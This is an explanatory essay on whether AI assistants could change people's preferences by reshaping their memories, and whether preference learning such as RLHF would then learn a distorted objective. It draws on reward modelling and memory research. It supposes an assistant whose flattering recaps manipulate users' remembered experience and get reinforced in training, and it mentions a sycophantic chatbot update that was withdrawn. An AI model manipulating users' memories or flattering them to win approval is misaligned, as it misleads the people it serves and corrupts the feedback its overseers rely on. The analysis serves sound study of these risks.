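# Whether AI systems can shift human preferences by altering remembered experience

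## The question, and how AI systems learn what people want

Preference learning is a family of methods for fitting an AI system's objective to people's choices, ratings or comparisons. Developers rely on it for chatbots because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can pick the better of two. A preference here is a person's ranking of options, shown by what they say, rate or choose. People often rank options by remembering how things went before, and what they read, see or discuss after an event can change what they later recall of it. AI systems now write summaries of people's pasts, choose the photographs that illustrate them and discuss them with users. The question is whether such a system could shift what people want by changing what they remember, and whether methods that learn from people's preferences would then learn the wrong objective.

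Suppose a user goes on two trips and, during them, rates trip A 6 out of 10 for enjoyment and trip B 8 (the numbers are invented). Months later, an AI assistant makes a flattering recap of trip A. It picks the sunniest photographs, adds warm captions and leaves out the missed ferry. After reading it, the user remembers trip A as a 9. Trip B gets no recap and stays at 8. When the user next asks for holiday ideas, the assistant offers one plan like A and one like B, and the user picks the one like A. The developer includes that choice in the training data for the next version of the assistant.

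The user in this story answers honestly, and the recap doesn't have to say anything false, since leaving out the ferry may be enough. Psychologists would call the 6 and the 8 experienced utility, and the 9 remembered utility, meaning how good a past experience seems when a person recalls it. Products roughly like this exist. Lacsina reported in *Too many photos on your phone?* (September 2026) that Google's Gemini Spark assistant can find a person's best shots, edit them and build albums. Whether such an album raises anyone's remembered rating from 6 to 9 is a separate empirical question.

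### From comparisons to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train simulated robots and game-playing agents on goals that are hard to specify, such as doing a backflip. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers while the agent practised to score well on it. The agent learned the backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

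*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) applied the idea to language models, using a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, between four and nine at a time for the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. People paid to compare and rate answers are usually called annotators. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number predicting how well people would like that answer. Finally, the language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

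Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how choices come about. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, describe the usual one, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a hidden reward, r, and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

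The probability is 0.5 when the rewards are equal and rises towards 1 as A's reward advantage grows. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Suppose one point of enjoyment on the trips equals one unit of reward. If the user judges by the experience itself, rA − rB is 6 − 8 = −2, and the probability of picking A is about 0.12. If the user judges by memory after the recap, the difference is 9 − 8 = 1, and the probability rises to about 0.73. These figures depend on the scale. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a more general form in which a factor, β, multiplies the values and represents how reliably a person picks what they value more. With β at one half, the two probabilities become 0.27 and 0.62. But for any positive β, the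 recap moves the probability from below 0.5 to above it, because it changes the sign of the difference.

In training, the developer works backwards from the choices to the rewards that make them most probable. Suppose that many users are in the same position and 73 per cent of them choose A. The fitted difference between A's reward and B's is then about +1, whereas the users' experiences would have given −2. As Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons identify only differences between rewards, so rewards of 9 for A and 8 for B predict the same choices as rewards of 6 and 5. A developer who has only the choices therefore can't tell whether the users remembered one trip as better than it was, remembered the other as worse, or liked A better all along.

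Developers do allow for mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. In the trip example, this changes the probabilities only slightly, from 0.12 to 0.16 and from 0.73 to 0.71, so the problem remains. Random mistakes pull choices towards an even split, but with enough comparisons the developer can still recover the right order. If a recap shifts everyone's memory in the same direction, however, collecting more choices only gives a more precise estimate of +1. Whether +1 is an error depends on whether experience or memory ought to count, which is open to dispute. The formula also uses the same rA before and after the recap, so it cannot represent a change over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise this assumption of static preferences as a general weakness of alignment methods that treat a person's preferences as a reward function.

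Errors in the reward model start to affect behaviour once developers train the language model against it. They train the model to maximise the average predicted reward minus a penalty that grows as it moves away from the version it started from. Liu and colleagues write the penalty as τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities for its answers differ from the old model's. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and strong optimisation can find answers that exploit its flaws. The penalty slows every kind of change, but it doesn't address the trip problem, where the reward model may predict people's choices accurately but the choices themselves have shifted. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons,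 but they start from the same sort of data.

Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the best current model, fitting a new reward model and training again. The trained system can therefore change the next round of comparisons, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also notes. Usually this means that people have different answers to compare, but in the trip example the person comparing them has changed too.

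Most of the feedback in these studies, however, needs very little memory. The people who compared clips for Christiano and colleagues typically answered within three to five seconds. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), annotators at Meta who rank replies for its social chatbots see the character's description, the conversation so far and the replies. Feedback from users also tends to concern the reply on the screen. Nie and colleagues predicted which replies would earn a thumbs-up or keep a user talking, and used the predictions to select training examples. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for "love" reactions. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company withdrew the update within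 days because the model had become too eager to please.

Recollection-based feedback is a rating or choice that depends on recalling a past experience. A user would give it when judging whether last month's advice worked out, for example, or when picking a holiday by thinking back to earlier ones. Some training needs no human judgement of the answers because a program can check them, as it can in much of mathematics. The worry about memory therefore applies to part of preference learning, and its importance depends on how large that part is.

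### How later information gets into a memory

People rebuild a memory each time they recall it. The best-known early source for this view is the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who tested people's memory for stories and drawings. *State-Dependent Memory* explains that people store fragments of an event, often mixed with some inference, and fill them out during recall with general knowledge and conventional ideas. Material they encounter after the event also influences the result. The user in the illustration may have stored a harbour, a good meal and an hour in a queue. When they think back to trip A, they reconstruct the rest, and the recap is now part of the material they use.

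*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) defines false memories as recollections of events that did not occur or that differ significantly from what did. One well-studied way to produce them is the misinformation effect, in which misleading information encountered after an event changes a person's memory of it. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* describes the three stages researchers usually use to study the effect. People witness an event, encounter misinformation about some of its details, and then try to recall the original. In a classic experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. The estimates varied with the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "contacted".

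The recap in the illustration changes how good trip A seems in retrospect, which is a bit different from changing someone's memory of a detail that has a right answer, such as the speed of a car. Evidence about memory for details therefore doesn't automatically apply to memory of enjoyment. *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* reports that even the standard laboratory effects, which are inventing a whole event, misremembering a word from a list and absorbing misinformation about a scene, correlate only very weakly with each other. Researchers suspect that each has a separate mechanism.

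A prominent explanation for the misinformation effect is source confusion, in which a person mistakes later information for part of the original event. In one model described in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, both versions survive in memory, and the error occurs when the person retrieves the wrong one. Shao and colleagues tested this by having people view scenes and then read summaries with some details altered, a procedure similar to an AI recap. If the model is right, prompting people to consider where they learned a detail might help them recall the original. Imagination can cause the same confusion. People sometimes mistake imagined events for real ones, and suggestion may make this more likely, according to *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories*. An assistant that illustrates a trip could contribute to this confusion by giving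 people images to use when they imagine it.

Psychologists also distinguish believing that an event happened from recollecting it, which means re-experiencing it with vivid images. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* gives the example that people believe they were born but don't recollect it. People can also recollect an event they no longer believe happened. *Unringing the bell* recounts the case of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who had a childhood memory of his nanny fighting off a kidnapper. As an adult he learned that she had made the story up, but the vivid image stayed with him.

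The distinction between belief and recollection matters here because belief is easier to change. Zhang, Otgaar and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust*, summarise research in which false beliefs form more readily than false recollections, and in which the credibility of the source affects belief but not the vividness of the recollection. They also describe a theory by the psychologist Hartmut Blank, in which people check what comes to mind against outside evidence, such as photographs or other people's accounts, before deciding what to report. An AI recap can serve as that outside evidence. A user might come to believe that trip A was wonderful because the album makes it look so, without recollecting any more pleasure, and choose the next holiday accordingly. Experiments don't always separate belief from recollection. *Creating Memories for False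 Autobiographical Events in Childhood* notes that studies vary considerably in what they count as a false memory. A study that accepts belief alone will tend to find more false memories than one that requires recollection.

Reconstructing a memory doesn't necessarily make it unreliable, as *Why might animals remember?* argues. A procedure that reliably induces errors in a laboratory also doesn't establish how often people make such errors in ordinary life, so it would be a mistake to conclude that memory is generally a poor guide. Some reconstruction may even be useful. *Defending the narrative self* discusses the view, held by Bartlett and more recently by the psychologist Daniel Schacter, that people update memories in ways that serve their present needs. For example, a missed ferry that spoiled an afternoon may deserve less weight a year later, with or without a recap.

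### Four claims that must all hold

For the worry to be sound, each of these has to be true:

1. AI output changes people's memories of their experiences.
2. The changed memories change people's preferences.
3. The changed preferences reach the data that developers train on.
4. Training then reinforces the behaviour that changed the preferences.

No study appears to follow the same people through the whole sequence, so the case depends on combining separate bodies of evidence. If one step doesn't happen, the problem that remains depends on which step it is. If AI output alters memories and preferences but the changes never reach the training data, users may still have a complaint, but preference learning is unharmed. If the changes reach the data but training doesn't reinforce the recaps, developers get a distorted reward model, but there is no pressure towards further distortion.

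Experiments with random assignment can test whether AI output changes memories. Chan and colleagues, for instance, showed 200 people a video of an armed robbery, asked some of them misleading questions through a survey or a chatbot, and tested their memory immediately and again a week later. The comparison group is essential because people misremember things even without misleading questions.

Most experiments on whether changed memories change preferences involve no AI. Psychologists have suggested to people that something happened in their childhood, often involving a food, or have altered their memories of a product or a choice, and then measured what they wanted. Such studies need to measure memory and preference separately, because the suggestion might change the preference directly, as an advertisement can, rather than through memory.

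Whether the changes reach the training data depends on what annotators and users see when they judge, how stable their judgements are, and how many bad labels it takes to distort a reward model. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators for choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has been swapped for another. Annotators picked the better of two AI responses and then, on some trials, had to justify the one they had rejected, which was labelled as their choice. This tests memory over a very short interval, whereas the trip example depends on memory over months.

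The claim about reinforcement is the hardest to test directly, and much of the work on it is mathematical. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model people whose reward functions an AI system's actions can change, and ask which training objectives favour changing those functions. Studies that follow users for weeks or months can add evidence on whether preferences shift in ordinary use.

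Training can reward a recap for changing a user's memory only if the recap gets credit for what the user does later. In Ouyang and colleagues' set-up, the model receives one prompt, gives one answer and gets a score, and the episode ends. If a recap made the user more enthusiastic about a later holiday plan, only the plan's score would rise. Training could still reinforce flattering recaps because people like them immediately, but that would happen even if nobody's memory changed. A recap could get credit for later behaviour if the developer trains on long series of exchanges, or chooses between versions of a system by how users behave over several days. Nie and colleagues compared versions of Meta's chatbots in seven-day tests, which might be long enough for an early conversation to affect a later choice, though they measured engagement, not memory.

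## How memories of past experience enter into preferences

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. Economists now use the word for the weight an outcome carries in someone's decisions, which they infer from the person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the first experienced utility and the second decision utility, and argue that the two can differ because people rely on memories of past experience when they choose. They imagine a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. The patient gasps and pulls back each time, but forgets the shock by the next morning and is again indifferent between the toasters. An economist who saw only the choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good.

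Kahneman and colleagues point out that people can learn from their own past only through what they remember of it, so if memory misrepresents an experience, later choices will be based on the memory rather than on what happened. Several theories describe how this happens. They differ mainly on how much of the past a person consults when choosing.

### The peak and the end

Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a person reports a moment to be as it happens. Total utility combines the moments of a whole episode. They make a few assumptions, chiefly that improving one part of an episode improves the whole, regardless of the other parts. From these they prove that total utility must be a sum over time, so an hour of steady pleasure counts twice as much as half an hour.

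Remembered utility differs from this sum. In a series of experiments, a much simpler formula, the peak-end rule, predicted remembered utility well. The rule averages how people felt at the most intense moment of an episode and in its final moments. The episode's length made almost no difference, a finding psychologists call duration neglect.

Suppose the user from the holiday illustration rates one day of trip A at four equally spaced times, on a scale from 0 (neither pleasant nor unpleasant) to 10. They give 7 to a morning walk, 9 to a swim, 3 to the wait for another ferry and 5 to dinner. The total is 24 and the average is 6. The peak is 9 and the end is 5, so the rule predicts a remembered rating of (9 + 5) / 2 = 7. The table shows how changes to the day affect these invented numbers.

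| Version of the day | Ratings in order | Total | Average | Peak-end prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 7, 9, 3, 5 | 24 | 6 | 7 |
| Two more pleasant stretches in the middle | 7, 9, 6, 6, 3, 5 | 36 | 6 | 7 |
| A mildly pleasant stretch added at the end | 7, 9, 3, 5, 3 | 27 | 5.4 | 6 |
| No wait for the ferry | 7, 9, 5 | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| The swim comes last | 7, 3, 5, 9 | 24 | 6 | 9 |

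The longer day contains 50% more enjoyment, but the user should remember it as no better. Adding a mildly pleasant stretch at the end increases the day's total enjoyment but makes the memory of it worse. The last two rows show what would happen if the rule applied to an album edited for the AI recap. Leaving out the ferry wouldn't change the remembered rating, because the wait was neither the peak nor the end, but closing the album with the swim would raise the rating to 9. This is an extrapolation, since the rule describes how people sum up something they have just lived through, and no one in these experiments saw a rearranged version afterwards.

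In one of the experiments that Kahneman and colleagues review, people watched short film clips, some pleasant (a coral reef) and some horrible (an amputation), and turned a knob to show how they felt from moment to moment. Each clip came in a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. The peak-end average correlated at 0.77 with people's later ratings of the pleasant clips and at 0.69 with their ratings of the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for the peak-end average, clip length correlated with those ratings at 0.06 and −0.02, respectively. Patients having a colonoscopy, who reported their discomfort every minute, showed much the same pattern. Their procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied a lot in length, but length correlated at only 0.03 with how bad patients later judged the procedure to be.

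A stronger test came from a randomised trial with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination had finished. This was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than what came just before, and the patients who had the longer procedure later rated it better than the others rated theirs.

To find out whether these effects on memory carry over into preference, researchers asked 32 people to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, still an unpleasant temperature. The participants then chose which trial to repeat, and 69 per cent chose the long one. Of the 21 whose pain had dropped noticeably during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose it, compared with five of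 the other 11. Most participants knew which trial had been longer, and they pulled their hands out as soon as they could. When people choose between side-by-side descriptions of two such trials, they almost always pick the shorter, so the mistake seems to come from comparing two remembered impressions. An accurate written record might therefore bring some choices closer to what people actually experienced.

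Applying these findings to holidays is a large extrapolation. Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that the episodes in their studies were short, that the participants were passive and that no episode mixed pleasure with discomfort. A week's holiday differs in all three respects. The experiments also changed the memory by changing the experience itself, whereas a recap would have to change the memory months after the experience.

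Mitsokapas and Harris (2021), in *Decision-making with distorted memory*, use a mathematical model to ask what happens when someone keeps choosing by remembered peaks. Their agent chooses repeatedly between two options and remembers only the best outcome, U, that each has ever produced:

P(A) = exp(UA / T) / (exp(UA / T) + exp(UB / T))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with remembered peaks as the rewards and 1/T in place of β, so a larger T means noisier choices. A remembered peak can only rise. An option that starts well gets chosen more often, which gives it more chances to raise its peak, and with too little noise the agent can end up permanently choosing the option that is worse on average. Some noise helps because it keeps the agent trying the alternative. In this model, a recap that inflated the memory of an early visit would work like a lucky first outcome. Real people also remember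 disappointments, which should make it easier for them to switch away from the worse option.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson argue that people often work out a preference on the spot, by asking themselves a series of questions and answering from memory. Under this approach, known as query theory, someone choosing between CDs might first recall what they like about one of them and consider its faults only after running out of good points. People usually ask themselves these questions automatically. The peak-end account, by contrast, assumes that people already have a remembered value for an experience before they are asked about it.

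The order of recall matters because recalling some things makes related things temporarily harder to recall. Weber and Johnson give the example of trying to remember a new telephone number just after somebody has read out the old one. A homeowner setting a selling price thinks of the house's good features first, which makes the bad ones harder to recall. A buyer tends to begin with the drawbacks. Similarly, people think of good points first when asked which option they would pick, and of bad points first when asked which they would reject. A person can therefore form different preferences from the same memories.

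Memories also vary in how easily they come to mind. In a study by Naomi Mandel and Eric Johnson, people shopped for a sofa on a website. Some saw an opening page with a background of blue sky and clouds, which had made people think of comfort in earlier tests. They were more likely to choose a comfortable, expensive sofa over a cheaper, less comfortable one. Findings of this type call for some caution. Weber and Johnson also cite a well-known study in which people walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences that contained words associated with old age, but other laboratories have failed to reproduce that result.

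On this view, even measuring a preference can change it. Weber and Johnson describe research in which asking people one question, whether they intended to buy a computer, raised their computer purchases by about a third over the following months. They compare such "false preferences" to false memories, since a question can create either.

If query theory is right, a recap could shift a preference without altering any stored memory. Good points supplied just before the user starts to think about the next holiday would, for a while, keep the user from thinking of the queue and the missed ferry. The user might still recall both if asked directly, so a researcher who tested only the accuracy of the user's memory would miss the change in preference. This kind of interference is mostly short-lived, so the effect should depend on the recap arriving shortly before the choice.

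### Sampling a few episodes

The standard model of learning by trial and error is a running average. Each new outcome moves the estimated value of an option up or down, so the person doesn't need to remember individual occasions. *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* (Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues, 2017) compared this with a model in which people sample particular past occasions from memory when choosing and judge each option by those. The data came from 20 people who had chosen repeatedly between four slot machines whose payouts changed over time. The sampling model fitted each person's choices better than the running average did, and the version that fitted best sampled just one past occasion per option.

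A second experiment tested the idea by influencing what people recalled. Participants now chose between two machines. Each play won or lost $5 and came with a "ticket" showing a different photograph of an everyday object. Occasionally the researchers showed a photograph and asked whether the participant had seen it before. On average the photograph came from 39 trials earlier. If it came from a win on the blue machine, the participant became more likely to choose blue next, and if it came from a loss on blue, less likely. The reminder had about as much influence as a real win or loss two to three trials earlier. A running average can't explain this, because the photograph carried no new information about the machines.

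This experiment comes closest of any in this section to what an AI photo album does. The reminders were accurate, and they changed choices just by bringing one occasion to mind instead of another. However, the participants had good reason to memorise the tickets, and the researchers measured only the choice made immediately afterwards.

Sampling also explains why the number of remembered episodes should matter. Suppose someone judges a type of holiday by averaging n past examples, and a recap raises the remembered value of one of them from 6 to 9. The estimate rises by 3/n. That is the full 3 points if there has been only one such holiday, 0.3 if there have been ten and 0.06 if there have been fifty. A vivid episode comes to mind more readily than the rest. If it is v times as likely to come up as any other single episode, the expected shift is

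3 × v / (v + n − 1)

With v at 5, the shift is 2.5 points for two holidays, about 1.1 for ten and 0.3 for fifty. Vividness slows the decline but does not stop it. A person who draws only one memory at a time has the same average shift, but it varies from choice to choice, because most choices do not involve the altered holiday and a few depend on it entirely.

A recap of trip A could count against trip B in another way. According to *Cognitive and neural principles of a memory bias on preferential choices*, people who can't remember one of two options well tend to choose the one they do remember, even when it is fairly unattractive. The article's example is returning to a mediocre fast-food restaurant after forgetting the details of a better one. An assistant that reminds the user of trip A while they forget trip B might therefore shift the choice towards A, even if the user still rated A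 at 6.

### What remains without recollection

People with severe amnesia still choose according to their preferences, so preferences don't depend entirely on recollecting past episodes. Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, tested six people who had lived with amnesia for 3 to 29 years after damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for remembering events. The patients rated familiar foods one at a time and then chose between pairs of them. Their choices clearly followed their ratings, but the patients were less consistent than 14 healthy people of similar age and education and took almost twice as long. They were as quick and accurate as the healthy group at judging whether a cloud of dots was mostly blue or mostly yellow, which suggests that their difficulty was specific to weighing up what they wanted.

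Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, found something similar in a larger group. They looked for circular choices, such as picking a Rolo over a Bounty, a Bounty over a Mars bar, and a Mars bar over a Rolo. Among 31 epilepsy patients with hippocampal damage, 6.07 per cent of the possible triples of items were circular, compared with 2.75 per cent among healthy people and 3.37 per cent among patients whose epilepsy began elsewhere in the brain. Choosing at random would produce 25 per cent, so even the patients with hippocampal damage were mostly consistent. The comparison task, picking the larger of two numbers, was much easier than choosing chocolate, so these patients may have had more trouble with hard choices of any kind, not just those based on preference.

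Both results fit the idea that people store a general sense of how much they like something separately from their memories of particular occasions. Bakkour and colleagues note earlier evidence that simple links between an object and its value don't need the hippocampus. Forming new preferences may require it, however. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of research on brain damage, describes a gambling task in which players draw cards from several decks and normally come to favour the ones that pay better. Patients with hippocampal damage never developed that preference, even with no delay between cards.

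So a recap could change what a user recollects about a favourite food without changing how much they like it. But amnesia is an imperfect guide to distorted memory, because a missing memory makes choices noisier, while an altered one could push them in a particular direction. In the choice model from the previous section, hippocampal damage looks like a lower β, whereas a flattering recap would change the reward r.

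Habit also limits the influence of memory. In *Incidental exposure to hedonic and healthy food features affects food preferences*, Dutriaux, Papies and colleagues (2021) had people tick the qualities that applied to 48 foods, in what looked like a consumer survey. One group saw qualities related to pleasure, such as tasty or filling, and another saw qualities related to health. A day later, both groups and a third that had not taken the survey, 617 people in all, said how much they would want each food for a particular meal. Compared with the third group, people who had considered pleasure had a stronger preference for tasty foods over healthy ones. Thinking about health had no overall effect.

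How often people ate a food predicted their preference for it better than anything else the researchers measured. The number of qualities people had ticked was strongly related to preference for foods they ate occasionally, but had little relation to preference for foods they ate often. One would expect this pattern if a small addition to a large store of experience has little effect. It's weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the researchers couldn't assign people their eating habits, and someone who already likes olives will probably tick more good things about them. The survey also asked about general qualities of foods, not memories of particular meals.

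### When the choice comes first

People who prefer trip A and remember it fondly may remember it that way because they prefer it. Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, review experiments in which people choose between options with several features and later try to recall which option had which feature. Someone who bought a house with a hole in the roof, and turned down one with a wonderful view, may remember that the house they bought had the view. People tend to misremember in favor of the option they chose, mostly by recalling good features that it never had.

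The act of choosing seems important, since people's memories didn't favour an option that experimenters had assigned to them unless they believed the assignment was made in their best interest. People's beliefs about what they chose can matter more than their actual choice. In one experiment, participants who misremembered their decision also misremembered the options' features in favour of the one they wrongly believed they had picked. An assistant that kept a faulty record of a user's decisions might therefore change how the user remembers the options. This effect would resemble choice blindness, though nobody in these studies received false information after choosing.

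Lind and colleagues consider the evidence solid only for this swapping of features, and only when people pick features from a list instead of recalling them unaided. The evidence is thinner for the other errors they looked for, which include distorting a fact (remembering the house as nearer to work than it was), inventing a feature, and forgetting the chosen option's faults. The longest delay in the studies was two days.

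Making a choice can also alter later choices when people don't see the outcome. Luettgau, Tempelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Decisions bias future choices by modifying hippocampal associative memories*, taught people to associate images with rewards and then had them choose between images without showing any result. Afterwards, people preferred images they had chosen to others of equal value and neglected those they had rejected. Brain scans showed changes in how the hippocampus represented the link between image and reward, and these changes correlated with the later bias.

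A correlation between good memories and strong preferences can't show which produced the other. To test whether memories shape preferences, an experiment has to change the memory first and then measure the preference, as researchers have tried to do by suggesting false childhood experiences with food. Memories and preferences could also influence each other. A user who picks trip A because it is cheap may later remember it as the prettier one, and then pick a similar trip next time for the scenery. Lind and colleagues consider it an open question how much such memory errors worsen later decisions.

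### Which preferences should depend most on memory

These theories and findings suggest that a change in memory should most affect preferences about things a person has done once or rarely, especially long ago, and least affect preferences about things they do all the time.

| Past experience | Example of a choice | Expected influence of a changed memory | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once or rarely, long ago | Which country to visit again | Largest | Inference from sampling models |
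| Occasional | Whether to order a dish eaten twice a year | Moderate | Indirect evidence, for foods only (Dutriaux and colleagues) |
| Frequent | What to have for breakfast | Smallest | Indirect evidence for foods, including the consistent choices of people with amnesia (Bakkour and colleagues); inference for everything else |

Research on consumers supports the bottom row too. According to *Constructing Stable Preferences*, a first-time buyer of a pushchair has to work out how much weight matters compared with other features, while an experienced buyer has settled on a narrower range of acceptable models. Frequent experience also corrects mistaken memories. Someone who wrongly remembers a café as excellent will find out on the next visit, but a false memory of a honeymoon may never be corrected because the experience may not be repeated.

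The ordering is least certain for distant experiences. Old memories have had more time to absorb later information, and fewer details may survive to contradict a recap. But Bornstein and colleagues assumed in their model that people are more likely to sample recent occasions, which would give an old holiday less weight whenever a newer one is available. Distance should therefore matter most when the old experience is the only one of its kind. The ordering also describes current preferences and explains little about how they began. A daily habit may have started with a first visit that the person remembered as better than it was.

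A researcher could test the ordering by recruiting people who had been to the same kind of place once, five times or fifty times, and giving a random half of each group a flattering recap of one visit. The recap might raise remembered enjoyment less among people with more visits, who have more to check it against, so the researcher would compare the change in preference per point of change in remembered enjoyment of that visit. If people sample their memories of the visits equally, this ratio should be five times smaller after five visits than after one, and fifty times smaller after fifty. It should fall more slowly if the altered visit is especially vivid, but if it doesn't fall at all as the number of visits rises, the ordering is wrong.

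## Experiments that suggest false childhood events and measure food preferences

In a series of experiments that began around 2005, psychologists used false stories to change what people believed about their childhoods, then measured what they wanted to eat. Because the researchers chose at random who heard the false story, a difference between the groups can't be explained by people who already like a food remembering it more fondly. None of these experiments involved AI, but they test more directly than the studies of pain, slot machines and amnesia whether changed memories change preferences.

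*The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events* (Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold, 2015) describes the usual procedure, which takes two sessions a week apart. In the first, students rate how sure they are that each of about 20 food-related events happened to them before age ten, from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). They also rate how much they like about 60 foods and how willing they would be to eat various dishes at a party or restaurant. The food being studied appears somewhere in the middle of each list.

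A week later, each student receives a profile that a computer has supposedly worked out from their answers. Most of it is filler, such as having disliked spinach. Some students' profiles also include a false event, such as "you got sick eating egg salad" or "you loved asparagus the first time you tried it". The students usually spend a few minutes picturing where the event might have happened and who was there. They then fill in the questionnaires again and say whether they remember the event, believe it happened without remembering it, or are positive that it didn't happen.

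Researchers call someone a believer if their confidence in the event rose and they reported at least a belief in it. A rise from 2 to 4 is enough, so a believer may still think the event probably didn't happen.

### Ice cream and asparagus

Daniel Bernstein, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues tried the method on fattening foods in 2005. In their first experiment, with 131 students, they told some that strawberry ice cream had once made them ill and others that chocolate chip cookies had. According to *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, average confidence in the event rose by half a point for the ice cream and fell slightly for the cookies, and only 18 per cent of the students became "believers", who accepted that the event had happened. A second experiment, with 204 students, used only the ice cream and had them dwell on the story. Confidence rose by between 0.5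 and 1.1 points, depending on the exercise, compared with 0.2 in the control group. Believers then reported liking strawberry ice cream less. Wang, Otgaar and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Consequences of Implicit and Explicit Beliefs on Food Preferences* that 82 per cent of the believers had no memory of the event.

Positive suggestions can also change food preferences. In *Asparagus, a Love Story*, Laney, Morris and colleagues (2008) told students that they had loved asparagus as children. Their analysis included only students who initially doubted this, 97 in one experiment and 73 in another. Among those who heard the suggestion, confidence that it was true rose by about 2.5 points in both experiments, compared with 0.2 and 1.1 points in the control groups, and about half became believers. In the first experiment, believers rated their liking for asparagus at 6.1 out of 8 on average,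 compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fourteen of the 51 people in the control group said they would never buy asparagus, but no believers said this.

These figures compare a selected half of one group with the whole of the other. But when Laney and colleagues compared everyone who heard the suggestion with everyone who didn't, they found no significant difference on any measure of preference in either experiment.

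### What people actually ate

People who say they dislike egg salad may still eat it. *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences* (Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment that measured what people took when offered food. The researchers told 120 of 180 students at Maastricht University that egg salad had made them ill in childhood, and said nothing about egg salad to the other 60. After the second round of questionnaires, a caterer brought in sandwiches with five fillings, supposedly as a thank-you. An experimenter who didn't know which students had been told they had been ill noted what each student took.

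Believers took fewer egg-salad sandwiches than the control group, by 0.63 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary), but nonbelievers also took fewer, by 0.81. The groups ate similar amounts of everything else. Every group averaged less than one egg-salad sandwich per person, so the difference in actual food was small.

Four months later, a different experimenter invited the students to what looked like an unrelated taste test, and 153 came. Believers again ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than the control group (by 0.66 standard deviations), and now also fewer than the nonbelievers (by 0.44). Geraerts and colleagues concluded that the suggestion had lasting effects only on people who believed it. They attributed the nonbelievers' earlier avoidance to the thought of being ill from egg salad, which would put almost anyone off it for a while. That explanation resembles query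 theory, in which a well-timed thought changes a choice without altering any stored memory.

Scoboria, Mazzoni and Jarry (2008), in *Suggesting childhood food illness results in reduced eating behavior*, told some students that they had probably been sick from spoiled peach yogurt as children. A week later, in a supposed marketing study, those students ate less yogurt of every flavour than the control group did, but just as many crackers. Only 11 people had received the suggestion, and their belief in the event hadn't measurably changed.

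Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues repeated the test with 122 students in *Personalized and not general suggestion produces false autobiographical memories and suggestion-consistent behavior* (2012). Some students received a personal report saying they had very probably been ill from peach yogurt, some read a fake health notice saying many other people had become ill from it, some got both, and some neither. Those who received the personal report also spent time imagining the event. A week or a month later, each student tasted three yogurts and three kinds of cracker and could then eat as much as they liked.

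The personal report reduced the amount of peach yogurt people ate by 0.53 standard deviations, adjusted for total yogurt eaten. The effect was about as large after a month as after a week. The health notice had no detectable effect, which suggests that people had to accept the illness as part of their own past, not just hear that a food was risky. Stated liking changed less consistently. It fell from 4.0 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale among students who received only the personal report, but hardly changed among those who also read the health notice.

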